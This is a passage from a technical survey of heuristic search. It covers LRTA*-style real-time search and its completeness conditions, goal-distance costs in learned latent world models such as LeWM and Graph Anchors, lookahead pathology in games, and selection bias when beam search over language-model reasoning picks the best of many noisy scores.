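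In mark-and-avoid, the agent marks every such state and heads for the best unmarked state on the frontier. If every frontier state is marked, it ignores the marks. The second version, move-to-border, still guides the agent in that case, by picking the frontier state whose value has risen least since the start and using the score to break ties. States near the edge of a depression usually need less correction than those deep inside, so this choice tends to lead the agent outwards.

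Both rules cut the rat's 26 moves to 18 in the grid with one-step lookahead. The paths first differ on turn 8, at (2,1). LRTA* drops back into (2,0), but the new rules exclude that cell because its value has already risen. The rat goes back along the middle row instead, reaches the top row at (5,2) and follows it to the exit.

On the game maps, move-to-border helped far more than mark-and-avoid:

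| Lookahead | RTAA* path cost | With mark-and-avoid | With move-to-border |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,146,014 | 958,795 | 109,337 |
| 16 | 188,346 | 151,737 | 41,145 |
| 128 | 25,682 | 23,217 | 11,924 |
| 512 | 7,704 | 6,892 | 5,205 |

The order-of-magnitude gain occurs only with very little search. At a lookahead of 512, move-to-border shortens the path by about a third. The new rules also take longer to choose the next state, and Hernández and Baier found no significant benefit from adding mark-and-avoid to RTAA* when both had equal time per search. In 60,000 runs on the game maps, move-to-border gave a shorter path than plain RTAA* in 71.2 per cent and a longer one in 8.3 per cent.

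In mazes, it did worse than plain RTAA* in 19.4 per cent of runs. A longer lookahead did not always help there, as the average path cost with move-to-border rose from 443,773 at a lookahead of 1 to 804,990 at a lookahead of 2.

Hernández and Baier attribute some of the failures to narrow corridors. Once an agent has raised the values across the full width of a corridor, it treats the corridor as blocked, even if it leads to the goal. In one constructed example, an agent using mark-and-avoid marks its starting cell and then visits every cell to the right of two walls before it comes back. With suitable tie-breaking, plain RTAA* reaches the goal quickly in the same grid, so the gap between the two grows without limit as the grid gets wider. Longer lookahead can make blocking a corridor more likely, because each search updates more cells at once. Hernández and Baier saw little improvement at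 long lookaheads in a maze with corridors four cells wide, but did not see this problem on the game maps or in mazes with wider corridors. Depression avoidance also slows learning over repeated runs, because the agent updates fewer states in each run.

### What the guarantee requires

Korf proved that LRTA* always reaches the goal if the state space is finite, every step has a positive cost, every heuristic value is finite and the goal is reachable from every state. Suppose the agent went round a loop forever. Whenever it reached the state with the lowest value in the loop, it would raise that value, since the next state's value is at least as high and the step adds a cost. The values in the loop would grow without limit, so a state outside the loop would eventually have a better value and the agent would leave.

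The heuristic may even overestimate, but a single exaggerated value can cause a long delay. Thomas and Ruml give an example with two neighbouring states of value 0, where the only way to the goal leads through a third state of value $k$. The agent goes back and forth between the first two states until their values have risen to about $k$, updating each about $k/2$ times.

The other conditions are stricter, and the rat's grid shows what happens without each of them.

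**Positive costs.** Suppose the rat may stand still. If waiting a turn costs 1, each wait at (2,0) raises the cell's value by 1, so the rat moves on after at most two turns. If waiting costs 0, the lowest sum is 0 + 2, so the value stays at 2 and the rat never leaves.

**A finite space.** If the grid extends infinitely to the right, the rat that breaks ties by stepping away from the exit never turns round. Each cell it enters has three neighbours with equal values, so it moves one cell further along the bottom row.

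**Moves that can be undone.** Suppose the step from (2,0) to (3,0) drops the rat into a pit. The two open neighbours of (2,0) tie, so the rat falls in before it has learned anything about the pit, and raising the values inside does not get it out. Hernández and Baier exclude such cases by assuming that every move is reversible. Korf's slightly weaker condition allows a one-way step if the agent can still reach the goal by another route.

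This method assumes that the goal is reachable. With a wall at (0,1), the exit has no open neighbour and the rat wanders forever, unless its lookahead is large enough to cover every cell it can reach. It could still detect the problem from its table of values. The original grid has 16 open cells, so no shortest route can take more than 15 moves. Since the values never exceed the true distances, any value above 15 would prove that the exit is unreachable.

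LRTA* stops only because it checks whether the present state is the goal. Without that check, the rat would step onto the exit, raise the exit's value from 0 to 2 and walk on, as it would at any other cell. If the check relies on a distance sensor that sometimes reads zero one cell too early, the rat may stop at (0,1), and updating the heuristic does not correct the faulty check.

*Learning, Commitment, and Completeness in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Thomas and Ruml, 2026) shows that Korf's proof also had a gap. The proof fails when LRTA* looks more than one step ahead with a heuristic that is admissible but not consistent. In the paper's counterexample, six cells in a row have the heuristic values 5, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 5, and the way to the goal leads out through the ends. An agent on the fourth cell that looks two steps ahead chooses the second cell, which has a score of 2 + 1 = 3. This equals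 the fourth cell's current value, so the update changes nothing, and the agent moves to the third cell. From there, the fifth cell also has a score of 3, so the agent moves back to the fourth cell and repeats the two moves forever.

The fix is to use the highest value of $g + h$ anywhere along the best path, not just the value at its end. Here the intermediate cell gives 1 + 3 = 4, so the value at the agent's cell rises from 3 to 4, and further updates eventually let the agent leave the local minimum. Thomas and Ruml found the same fault in two of three existing algorithms for planning among moving obstacles. Less thorough updating had seemed attractive for that problem because it worked best when the agent had more time to search.

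All these methods assume the agent knows which state it is in, so they do not apply directly to a rat that has to infer its cell from a noisy sensor. *Minimax Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Koenig, 2001) extends LRTA* to actions with uncertain results and applies it to robots that know their maze but not their starting position or orientation.

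## Distance to the goal in learned world models

LRTA* keeps a table with one heuristic value for each state. A robot that works from camera images cannot do this, because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice. It also has no coordinates for calculating a Manhattan distance. Many recent planners therefore learn a model of the environment from recorded images and use distances in that model as their heuristic, but these planners can get stuck much as the rat does.

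### How a latent world model plans

A latent world model has an encoder, which turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers representing the state), and a predictor, which takes that vector and an action and predicts the vector of the next image. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained both parts together on recorded images and actions, without rewards. Their model, LeWM, turns each image into 192 numbers. One training term reduces the error of the predicted vectors, but an encoder could achieve that by giving every image the same vector. A second term prevents this by spreading the vectors out to follow a Gaussian distribution. Neither term requires the vectors of distant places to be further apart than the vectors of nearby places.

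The user specifies a goal with an image, which the encoder turns into a vector $z_g$. The planner scores a plan by the squared distance between this vector and the predicted vector at the end of the plan,

$$C = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the 192 pairs of numbers. This cost takes the place of the heuristic $h$. Its attraction is that a new goal needs only a new picture, with no new reward function.

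The actions are continuous, so the planner cannot list every sequence. LeWM uses the cross-entropy method, which repeats three steps.

1. Sample: it draws 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Score: it runs each sequence through the predictor and computes the cost of the final vector.
3. Refit: it keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and sets the mean and variance of the distribution to match them.

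After 10 to 30 rounds, the samples have concentrated around one plan. Each plan has five blocks of five steps, so the planning horizon is 25 steps. The agent carries out the whole plan, takes a new image and plans again. This planner scores only the final vector, like the rat that scores only the last cell of its plan.

The method can settle on a plan that does not minimize its objective, and drawing more samples makes this less likely. But if the objective itself has a local minimum in the environment, even the plan that minimizes it can lead there.

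Maes and colleagues tested LeWM on four tasks. The simplest, TwoRoom, shows a dot from above in two rooms connected by one door. The training data contain 10,000 episodes in which the dot heads for the door and then for a target in the other room. LeWM did worse here than two other latent world models, PLDM and DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple environment is hard to spread over a 192-dimensional Gaussian. They could still read the dot's position accurately from LeWM's vectors, which suggests that the problem is in the predictor or the planning.

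### Where the distance stops rising

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) traced the failures on distant goals to the planning objective. Singh's retrained copy of LeWM reached 94 per cent of TwoRoom goals 25 steps away, but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away. The predictor was good enough, since the planner never looks more than 25 steps ahead and, even at 75 steps, the predictor's error was only 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

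Singh then encoded images of recorded positions and compared the distance between their vectors with the true distance between the positions, for 7,140 pairs.

| True distance (units) | Mean distance between vectors |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

The distance between vectors hardly rises once the goal is more than about 80 units away, and it falls beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal can look like progress. Of the 37 runs that failed to reach a goal 100 steps away, 26 ended farther from it than they began. The planner reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37 per cent of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6 per cent of those between 100 and 140.

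The fall from the highest average to the lowest value beyond it is less than 4 per cent, but an average over many pairs can hide larger dips around particular places. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) maps the cost of every position in TwoRoom for individual goals. It shows a low-cost area around each goal and other low-cost areas far away. In every failed run, the agent stayed in one such area until its time ran out. For one goal, the rank correlation between cost and path length was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole arena.

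You and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. If the vectors lie near a curved surface in the 192-dimensional space, two of them can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like two points on a rolled-up sheet of paper. Methods that use only each vector's nearest neighbours can unroll this surface into a recognisable floor plan of the two rooms. The vectors therefore contain the dot's position, but the straight-line distance between them is a poor guide to the route.

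### Changing only the cost

Singh tried two replacements for the cost and left the encoder, predictor and search unchanged. In one version, a linear formula decodes the dot's position from each vector, and the cost is the distance between the two decoded positions. In the other, a small neural network predicts how many steps apart two vectors are. Singh trained it on pairs of images from the same episode, without giving it any positions.

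The table compares the costs on goals 100 steps away. Its third column compares pairs of positions in opposite rooms with pairs in the same room that are a similar spatial distance apart.

| Cost | Correlation with spatial distance | Cost across the wall, relative to the same room | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between vectors | 0.43 | 4% lower | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | the same | 88% |
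| Learned number of steps | 0.82 | 24% higher | 98% |

Like the rat's Manhattan distance, the decoded-position cost ignores the wall. It still does well because spatial distance is a good guide in open space. The learned number of steps is a worse estimate of spatial distance, but it accounts for the detour through the door. For positions 40 to 60 units apart, it predicts about 35 steps if they are in the same room and about 45 if the wall separates them.

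The learned number of steps estimates reachability, which is how many steps it takes to get from one state to another, while spatial distance measures only proximity. The true cost-to-go $h^*$ also measures reachability. The number of steps between two recorded images is only an upper limit on $h^*$, because the recorded route may not be the shortest. In TwoRoom the dot heads straight for the door, so the limit is probably close to $h^*$. It would be looser if the recorded agent had wandered.

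Both new costs improve on the original by far more than chance could explain. The difference between them is less certain, because their success rates of 98 and 88 per cent are 49 and 44 successes in 50 runs. The comparison across the wall, which uses 460,320 pairs, is better evidence that the learned cost captures reachability.

With the learned cost, the planner reached 98 per cent of goals at both 25 and 100 steps, while still looking only 25 steps ahead. It reached 92 per cent of the distant goals even when Singh cut the time limit from 150 steps to 50. The better heuristic made up for the short horizon.

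### A learned cost on another model

With the weights that Maes and colleagues released, the ranking of the two new costs reverses. Planning reaches 14 per cent of distant goals with the original cost, 70 per cent with the decoded-position cost and 34 per cent with the learned number of steps.

Singh attributes this to a mismatch between training and use. The network learned from pairs of real images, but during planning it compares a predicted vector with the vector of the goal image. In Singh's model the predicted vectors are close to real ones, so the network's average error rises only from 12.5 to 12.9 steps. With the released model, which predicts less accurately, the error rises from 10.4 to 18.0 steps. A neural network's outputs can be erratic on inputs unlike its training data, whereas a linear formula degrades more gradually.

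Singh retrained the network with predicted vectors included. On the released model, the retrained network's error was 7.4 steps for real vectors and 8.2 for predicted ones, but this version reached only 34 per cent. The mismatch Singh measured therefore doesn't explain the whole gap. One likely reason is that the added vectors came from recorded actions, while the cross-entropy method also tries action sequences that were never recorded.

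The fault in the original cost also depends on how the model was trained. In two of the four trained versions of LeWM that Singh compared, the distance between vectors kept rising with true distance. These two reached 80 and 66 per cent of distant goals with the original cost, while the other two reached 26 and 14 per cent. The versions differed in several training settings at once, so Singh could not identify the cause.

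Singh also says that models that predict less accurately reach distant goals more often. The figures do not quite fit this pattern, because the released model predicts less accurately than Singh's main model and also reaches fewer distant goals. All these results come from one environment, with one training run for each version and 50 test runs for each comparison.

### How far away the distance gives a direction

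A planner only needs to identify which of two nearby states is closer to the goal. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a graph of recorded images.

The nodes of the graph are images taken every fifth step of each episode. A one-way link joins each image to the next one from the same episode. Two-way links join it to any of its ten nearest neighbours for which the squared distance between their vectors is below the median for one recorded block of five steps. These linked neighbours are nearly always from other episodes. The graph distance between two images is the number of links on the shortest path between them.

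Take an image $h$ links from a goal $g$, and two of its neighbours, $u$ and $u'$, where $u$ is closer to the goal along the graph. The ranking accuracy is the probability that the distance between vectors also puts $u$ closer:

$$\rho(h) = \Pr\big[\|z_u - z_g\|^2 < \|z_{u'} - z_g\|^2\big].$$

A value of 1 means that the cost always ranks the neighbours correctly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. PointMaze-Medium is a maze of corridors, and Reacher is a two-jointed arm. In Push-T, the agent must push a T-shaped block into position, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube.

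| Environment | One link from the goal | Six links from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze-Medium | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| TwoRoom | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Reacher | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Push-T | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Cube | 0.99 | 0.77 |

In the navigation tasks, ranking accuracy is nearly perfect beside the goal but falls to between 0.50 and 0.59 by six links away. Sakib and colleagues found a similar decline with five other ways of representing images, including raw pixels. In a larger maze, training LeWM for ten rounds instead of one raised the accuracy at six links only from 0.55 to 0.57. They also checked the result without a graph, by comparing the costs of the next and previous recorded images. In PointMaze-Medium, the next image had the lower cost 98 per cent of the time three blocks before the goal, but only 32 per cent of the time ten blocks before it.

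A goal 200 steps away in this maze is typically 34 links away. Only 48 per cent of LeWM's decisions brought the agent closer to the goal, and after 15 decisions the agent was still 28 links away. The number of decisions an agent needs grows in proportion to the distance if it moves towards the goal at a steady average rate, but with the square of the distance if it has no consistent direction and moves like a random walk.

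### Aiming at a nearby point on a recorded route

The distance between vectors is reliable over a single link between similar images, so a chain of these links can measure a long route more accurately than a direct comparison of its two ends. In PointMaze-Medium, Sakib and colleagues checked almost a million links and found none that crossed a wall.

Their method, Graph Anchors, uses the graph to choose an intermediate goal. Before a run, it uses one backward search to find the shortest path from every node to the goal. Each time the agent replans, the method finds the node most similar to the current image, follows its shortest path for six links and uses the image there as the target, called the anchor. If the goal is at most six links away, or if no path leads to it, the target is the goal itself.

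Aiming at an anchor six links away is a compromise. In one set of PointMaze-Medium runs, the agent reached 57 per cent of goals with anchors two links away, 89 per cent with six and 35 per cent with twelve. If the anchor is very close, the agent makes little progress with each plan. If it is distant, the ranking becomes unreliable again.

The argument that progress towards the anchor is also progress towards the goal uses the triangle inequality. Let $d$ be the graph distance, $x$ the agent's present node, $a$ the anchor and $g$ the goal. Since $a$ lies on a shortest path,

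$$d(x,g) = d(x,a) + d(a,g).$$

Suppose the agent moves to a node $y$ that is closer to the anchor, so $d(y,a) < d(x,a)$. The route from $y$ through the anchor cannot be shorter than the best route from $y$ to the goal. Therefore

$$d(y,g) \le d(y,a) + d(a,g) < d(x,g).$$

For example, suppose the agent is 34 links from the goal and six links from its anchor. If it moves to two links from the anchor, it is then at most 30 links from the goal.

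The argument does not guarantee that the agent gets closer to the anchor, because the planner still minimises the distance between vectors, which can rank states differently from the graph distance. But six recorded blocks take 30 steps, so a 25-step plan can end close to the anchor, where the ranking is reliable. The intermediate goal beyond the rat's wall failed because the Manhattan distance could not guide the rat to it. A nearby anchor on a recorded route is less likely to have this problem.

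Sakib and colleagues varied the target and the search separately. The longer search looks ten blocks ahead instead of five. It also scores a plan by how close it gets to the target at any point, not just at the end, so the agent can pass through an anchor without stopping.

| Target | Search | PointMaze-Medium, 200 steps | TwoRoom, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original | 12% | 32% |
| Goal | Longer | 9% | 61% |
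| Anchor | Original | 85% | 66% |
| Anchor | Longer | 87% | 94% |

In the maze, changing the target accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In TwoRoom, both changes help.

You et al. also use a graph of images, but they use the length of the shortest path as the planner's cost instead of choosing an intermediate target. For TwoRoom goals 75 steps away, this raised success from 27 to 95 per cent. The path-length cost still did better than the original cost when a simulator made perfect predictions, and the original cost still did worse when given four times as many candidate plans.

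### Routes missing from the recordings

If the recordings contain no path to the goal, Graph Anchors falls back on the distant goal and the original problem returns. Often the path exists only in pieces from different episodes, which the graph joins by linking similar images. When Sakib and colleagues removed these links, success in PointMaze-Medium fell from 86 to 6 per cent.

The agent can reach most goals even when the recordings are few or show unskilled movement, if they cover the maze. With 1 per cent of the episodes, it reached an average of 63 per cent of the goals, though the two sets of runs differed widely, at 74 and 52 per cent. With recordings of random movement, it reached 90 per cent.

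Too few images can also produce false shortcuts, because the nearest available neighbour may be far away. Sakib and colleagues tested You and colleagues' shortest-path method on a larger maze, using 5,000 of about 200,000 images. Almost 10 per cent of the method's links were longer than nearly all real five-step moves, and it reached 24 per cent of the goals, compared with 76 per cent for Graph Anchors. In the medium maze, the shortest-path method did better, reaching 100 per cent of the goals, compared with 85 per cent for Graph Anchors in its navigation setting.

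A recorded route can also go out of date. Graph Anchors replans after each new image but does not change the graph, so if someone closed a door after the recordings were made, it could keep sending the agent to that door. LRTA* would raise its estimates of the distance to the goal near the closed door until another route looked better. A planner that relies on recordings would need a similar way to remove links that no longer work.

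### When a longer horizon helps

Sakib and colleagues also tried more search towards the distant goal, using the closest-approach score throughout.

| Planning horizon | Candidate plans per round | PointMaze-Medium, 200 steps | TwoRoom, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 300 | 6% | 58% |
| 50 steps | 1,000 | 14% | 56% |
| 100 steps | 300 | 22% | 76% |
| 100 steps | 1,000 | 28% | 77% |

With the longer horizon, plans were long enough to reach the goals in TwoRoom but not in the maze, which may be why success stayed much lower in the maze. Extra candidates made little difference in TwoRoom.

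Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) test this explanation more clearly in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*. On 16 robot-arm tasks, they replaced the learned predictor with the real simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly. The planner looked five steps ahead and scored plans by the true distance from the hand and the objects to the target. When they moved the target from five to twenty steps ahead, success fell from 92 to 41 per cent. The learned model reached 40 per cent at twenty steps, so better prediction could not have solved the problem.

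With the learned model and an image of the completed task as the goal, extending the horizon from five to thirty steps raised success from 30 to 47 per cent with the same amount of computation, and to 52 per cent with six times as much. Keeping the five-step horizon but aiming at points five steps ahead on an expert's route raised success from 30 to 76 per cent. Nearby targets therefore helped more than a longer horizon, but they came from an expert's demonstration, which a robot facing a new task may not have.

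Looking further ahead therefore helps when a plan can reach states where the score reflects real progress. The rat gets out at a horizon of five because the cell beyond the wall has a lower heuristic value and is also closer to the exit by path. In the middle of PointMaze-Medium, a longer plan may reach only places that the cost ranks little better than chance. The planner then has more places to choose from but no reliable way to choose the right one, and selecting the lowest of many noisy scores creates further problems.

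### Other reachability costs

Several other groups have replaced the distance between vectors while keeping the world model fixed. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) changes only the cost function for a plan's final state, and Singh builds on its general argument against straight-line distance. In *Time-to-Goal*, Yu (2026) trained a cost function to rank states by how long before the goal they occur. Average success across four navigation and manipulation benchmarks rose from 32.7 to 63.0 per cent.

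*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) also learns a cost for a fixed model. It compares the learned cost with the path distance around walls, but does not use that distance in training. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the cost mattered more than the search method for TwoRoom goals 25 steps away. Planners with very different search methods nearly all solved these goals once they used a learned estimate of future success.

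Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, show that even random movement contains information about reachability. Their score compares how often a random walk is at $y$ a time $\tau$ after it was at $x$ with how often it is at $y$ overall. Call the logarithm of this ratio $G(x,y,\tau)$. For an idealised continuous walk,

$$\lim_{\tau \to 0} -4\alpha\tau\,G(x,y,\tau) = d_{\text{path}}(x,y)^2,$$

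where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the walk spreads and $d_{\text{path}}$ is the shortest distance around the walls. Over short times, the walk therefore contains the distance that the planner needs.

The planner compares the walk's chances of reaching the goal from different places. Over a short time, all of those chances are close to zero. Over a very long time, they are all nearly the same, because the starting place has little effect on where the walk ends up. Only intermediate times separate good moves from bad ones, and the best time is longer for more distant goals. Kong and colleagues combine several time lengths in one score. Their planner predicts only one step ahead, but it can follow long routes through mazes.

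### Results that disagree

Sakib and colleagues argue that the short range of the distance is a basic property of comparing whole images when walls separate the positions they show, since distances between raw pixels have the same short range. Other results suggest that some models can avoid the resulting failures. Du, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Prediction*, tested TwoRoom goals 75 steps away. LeWM reached 50 per cent, while PLDM, which also plans with distances between vectors, reached 96 per cent. Sakib and colleagues report 31 per cent for LeWM and 50 per cent for PLDM at the same distance, although their agents had 150 steps instead of 100. Training may account for part of the difference between the two PLDM results, as Sakib and colleagues trained PLDM for only one pass of 10,000 batches. Singh's two better versions of LeWM also show that the distance does not always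 stop rising in TwoRoom.

Du and colleagues also trained a model to predict actions directly from the current and goal images, without searching over plans. It reached 98 per cent of the same goals, and a simpler method that copies recorded actions reached 100 per cent. In Sakib and colleagues' tests, the copying method also did well in TwoRoom, but in PointMaze-Medium it reached only 51 per cent of goals 200 steps away, and in the larger maze it reached only 18 per cent of goals 400 steps away.

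Reachability costs have mixed results when a robot has to move objects. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) uses a learned temporal cost for TwoRoom and Reacher, but keeps the ordinary distance between vectors for Push-T and Cube. The shortest-path cost from You et al. improved results on Push-T and Cube by about 15 percentage points for the most distant goals.

Sakib and colleagues found a separate fault in nine object tasks. Moving the robot's hand by 5 centimetres changed the cost 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object just outside its target, so a planner could put the arm in the right place and leave the object behind. Even with perfect predictions from a simulator, a planner using this cost completed none of 72 attempts across six of the tasks. A planner using a learned temporal cost also completed none, because that cost mostly reflected how long the arm took to move.

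When Sakib and colleagues instead aimed the planner at an image 20 steps ahead in a demonstration, it completed 65 of the 72 attempts. Moving the arm as the demonstrator did also moved the object. For Push-T, they changed Graph Anchors to count a link between episodes as three moves, which favours continuous recorded pushes. This change, closer anchors and shorter plans together raised success from 30 to 71 per cent on goals 150 steps away.

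The distance between vectors can also be too coarse near the goal, where its ranking is usually best. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, estimated a robot hand's position from LeWM's vectors in a block-stacking task. The median error was 3.2 centimetres, but success required the hand to be within 2 centimetres. They added a training term that makes the vectors record the positions that determine success. This raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on Push-T and 3.4 on Cube, for goals only 25 steps away. They left out mazes and tasks with walls, where a precise position would still not be enough for the planner to choose the right way round.

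## When more search leads to worse choices

A longer horizon freed the rat because the longer plans reached cells where the heuristic was a good guide. Extra search can also lead to worse choices, even where there is no local minimum. Errors can build up as a search combines many estimates. A search that picks the best of many noisy scores tends to pick an option that looks better than it is because of an error in its score. A search can also reach states where the estimates are much worse than usual.

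### Errors that build up in games

Researchers first noticed this harm in two-player games. Minimax search looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions there with a heuristic and works backwards, taking the highest score on the program's turns and the lowest on the opponent's. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions. Researchers call this effect lookahead pathology, and Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) review the work on it in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*.

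In the original artificial games, each final position is a win or a loss independently of the others. A small calculation shows how errors can grow in such games. Suppose each position offers two moves. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Suppose also that 62 per cent of positions are won, which is the only share that stays the same from level to level, and that the heuristic misjudges 1 per cent of the positions at the horizon.

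- A lost position leads only to positions that the opponent wins. The search misjudges it if it misjudges either of them, so the error rate roughly doubles.
- A won position has only one winning move in 76 per cent of cases, and the search usually misjudges it if it misjudges that move. With two winning moves, it would have to misjudge both. The error rate therefore falls to about 76 per cent of what it was.

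Won and lost positions alternate along a line of good play, so the error rate grows by a factor of about 1.5 with every two moves above the search horizon. A rate of 1 per cent at the horizon becomes 1.5 per cent two moves above it and 7 to 8 per cent ten moves above it. In such a game, deeper search helps only if the heuristic's own error rate falls towards the end of the game faster than the search increases it.

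Nau and colleagues (2010) explained the pathology by three factors, finding it worst when there are many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and few distinct heuristic values. The calculation above makes the first two plausible. With ten moves instead of two, a lost position has ten children, and one misjudged child is enough to make it look won. If neighbouring positions are mostly won or lost together, a won position has several winning moves, so one mistake rarely matters.

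Real games have a lot of this similarity. Nau and colleagues found the pathology in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread. Deeper minimax search was a main reason the chess computer Deep Blue succeeded.

A maze has no opponent, so a path-finder takes a minimum at every level. If its heuristic is consistent, the lowest $g + h$ on the frontier can only rise towards the true cost as the search gets deeper. Deeper lookahead shortened the journeys of RTAA* on the game maps, and *Learning in Real-Time Search* (2011) reports the same for LRTA*. But a better estimate does not guarantee a better move, and Bulitko and colleagues have observed lookahead pathology in single-agent search, including path-finding.

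### Monte Carlo tree search

UCT averages the scores below each move instead of taking maxima and minima. Nguyen and Ramanujan designed a new family of games to find out whether UCT can get worse with more search. Every position is a win for one of the two players. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves loses it with a probability called the critical rate, so at a critical rate of 1, only one move keeps the win.

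Suppose each position has two moves, the critical rate is 1, and the first player is in a winning position. The table shows how many positions the first player can still win after the right move and after the wrong one.

| Further moves | Positions at this level | Winnable after the right move | Winnable after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
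| 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 22 | 21 |

The right move is ahead by exactly one position at every level, but deeper levels contain more positions. One move later the shares are 100 and 50 per cent, and five moves later they are 69 and 66 per cent. If the tree grows evenly, most of its nodes are at the deepest levels, so the averages for the two moves become nearly equal even if the heuristic scores every position correctly.

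Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that, at a critical rate of 1, UCT with a budget of $N$ nodes becomes pathological if its exploration constant is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}.$$

For 1,000 nodes, this constant is about 8,500, whereas the earlier worked example of UCT used constants of 1 and 2. The scores differ by at most 2, so with such a large constant they have almost no effect, and the search explores every branch about equally. The theorem therefore applies little to UCT as people normally use it.

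In their experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. They took the heuristic's values from evaluations by the chess program Stockfish. At a critical rate of 1, more search lowered accuracy for every exploration constant they tried, including ones far below the theorem's bound. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a high exploration constant. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. Minimax search showed a similar effect at critical rates of 0.7 and above. The heuristic had many distinct values, so a fine-grained score does not always prevent the pathology.

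In the older artificial games, UCT showed few signs of getting worse with more search. Chess may be closer to the new games, since 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had an estimated critical rate above 0.9. But the rate varies between chess positions, and they did not show that more search makes UCT worse in any real game.

### The best of many noisy scores

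*Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that tree search over a language model's reasoning is usually a single-agent problem too. Each node is a partial solution, the language model proposes next steps, and a scorer ranks the results. Beam search keeps the $k$ best partial solutions, extends each in several ways, and again keeps the best $k$. The scorer serves as the heuristic, and its errors cause problems even without an opponent.

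Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model a candidate's score as its true quality plus an error. The errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ (which earlier stood for the softmax function). Although each candidate's score is right on average, the highest of many scores is too high on average, because choosing the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors.

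The size of this bias follows from a short argument. Let $M$ be the largest of $m$ errors $\varepsilon_i$. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\big] = m\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because $e^{tM}$ is one of the terms in the sum and the others are positive. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le (\ln m)/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln m}/\sigma$, so

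$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}.$$

Dalal and colleagues reach the same expression through extreme value theory and use it as an approximation. It overstates the bias in small pools:

| Candidates | Approximate bias | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18σ | 0.56σ |
| 15 | 2.33σ | 1.74σ |
| 100 | 3.03σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.72σ | 3.24σ |

Now suppose a pool of $n$ candidates contains one correct candidate, whose true quality is higher than that of the $n-1$ wrong ones by $\Delta$. The correct candidate has an average error of zero, while the best-scoring wrong one has a bonus of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. The bonus equals the quality gap when the pool has

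$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

candidates. Dalal and colleagues call this the maximum useful pool and expect search to make results worse beyond it. If $\Delta/\sigma$ is 1, the limit is about 2.6 candidates. At 2.33 it is about 16, and at 3 it is about 91, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger search.

### A test with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues tested this on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used two scorers. The first was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model and needs no extra training. The search preferred solutions with low perplexity. The second was a process reward model, a network trained to score each step of a solution. With a beam of width $k$, the search generates $k$ continuations of each of the $k$ partial solutions, so a width of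 4 gives 16 candidates. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Scorer | Language model | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity | Llama | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity | Mistral | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Process reward model | Qwen | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Process reward model | Llama | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
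| Process reward model | Mistral | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

With perplexity as the scorer, width 4 brought no real gain for Qwen and lowered the other two models' results by 5.4 and 3.9 points. With the process reward model, results rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The scorer clearly matters, since it was the only thing that changed between the two halves of the table. The losses are less certain, as Llama's is only about one and a half times the combined standard error of the two results, although part of that error reflects differences between subjects that affect both widths.

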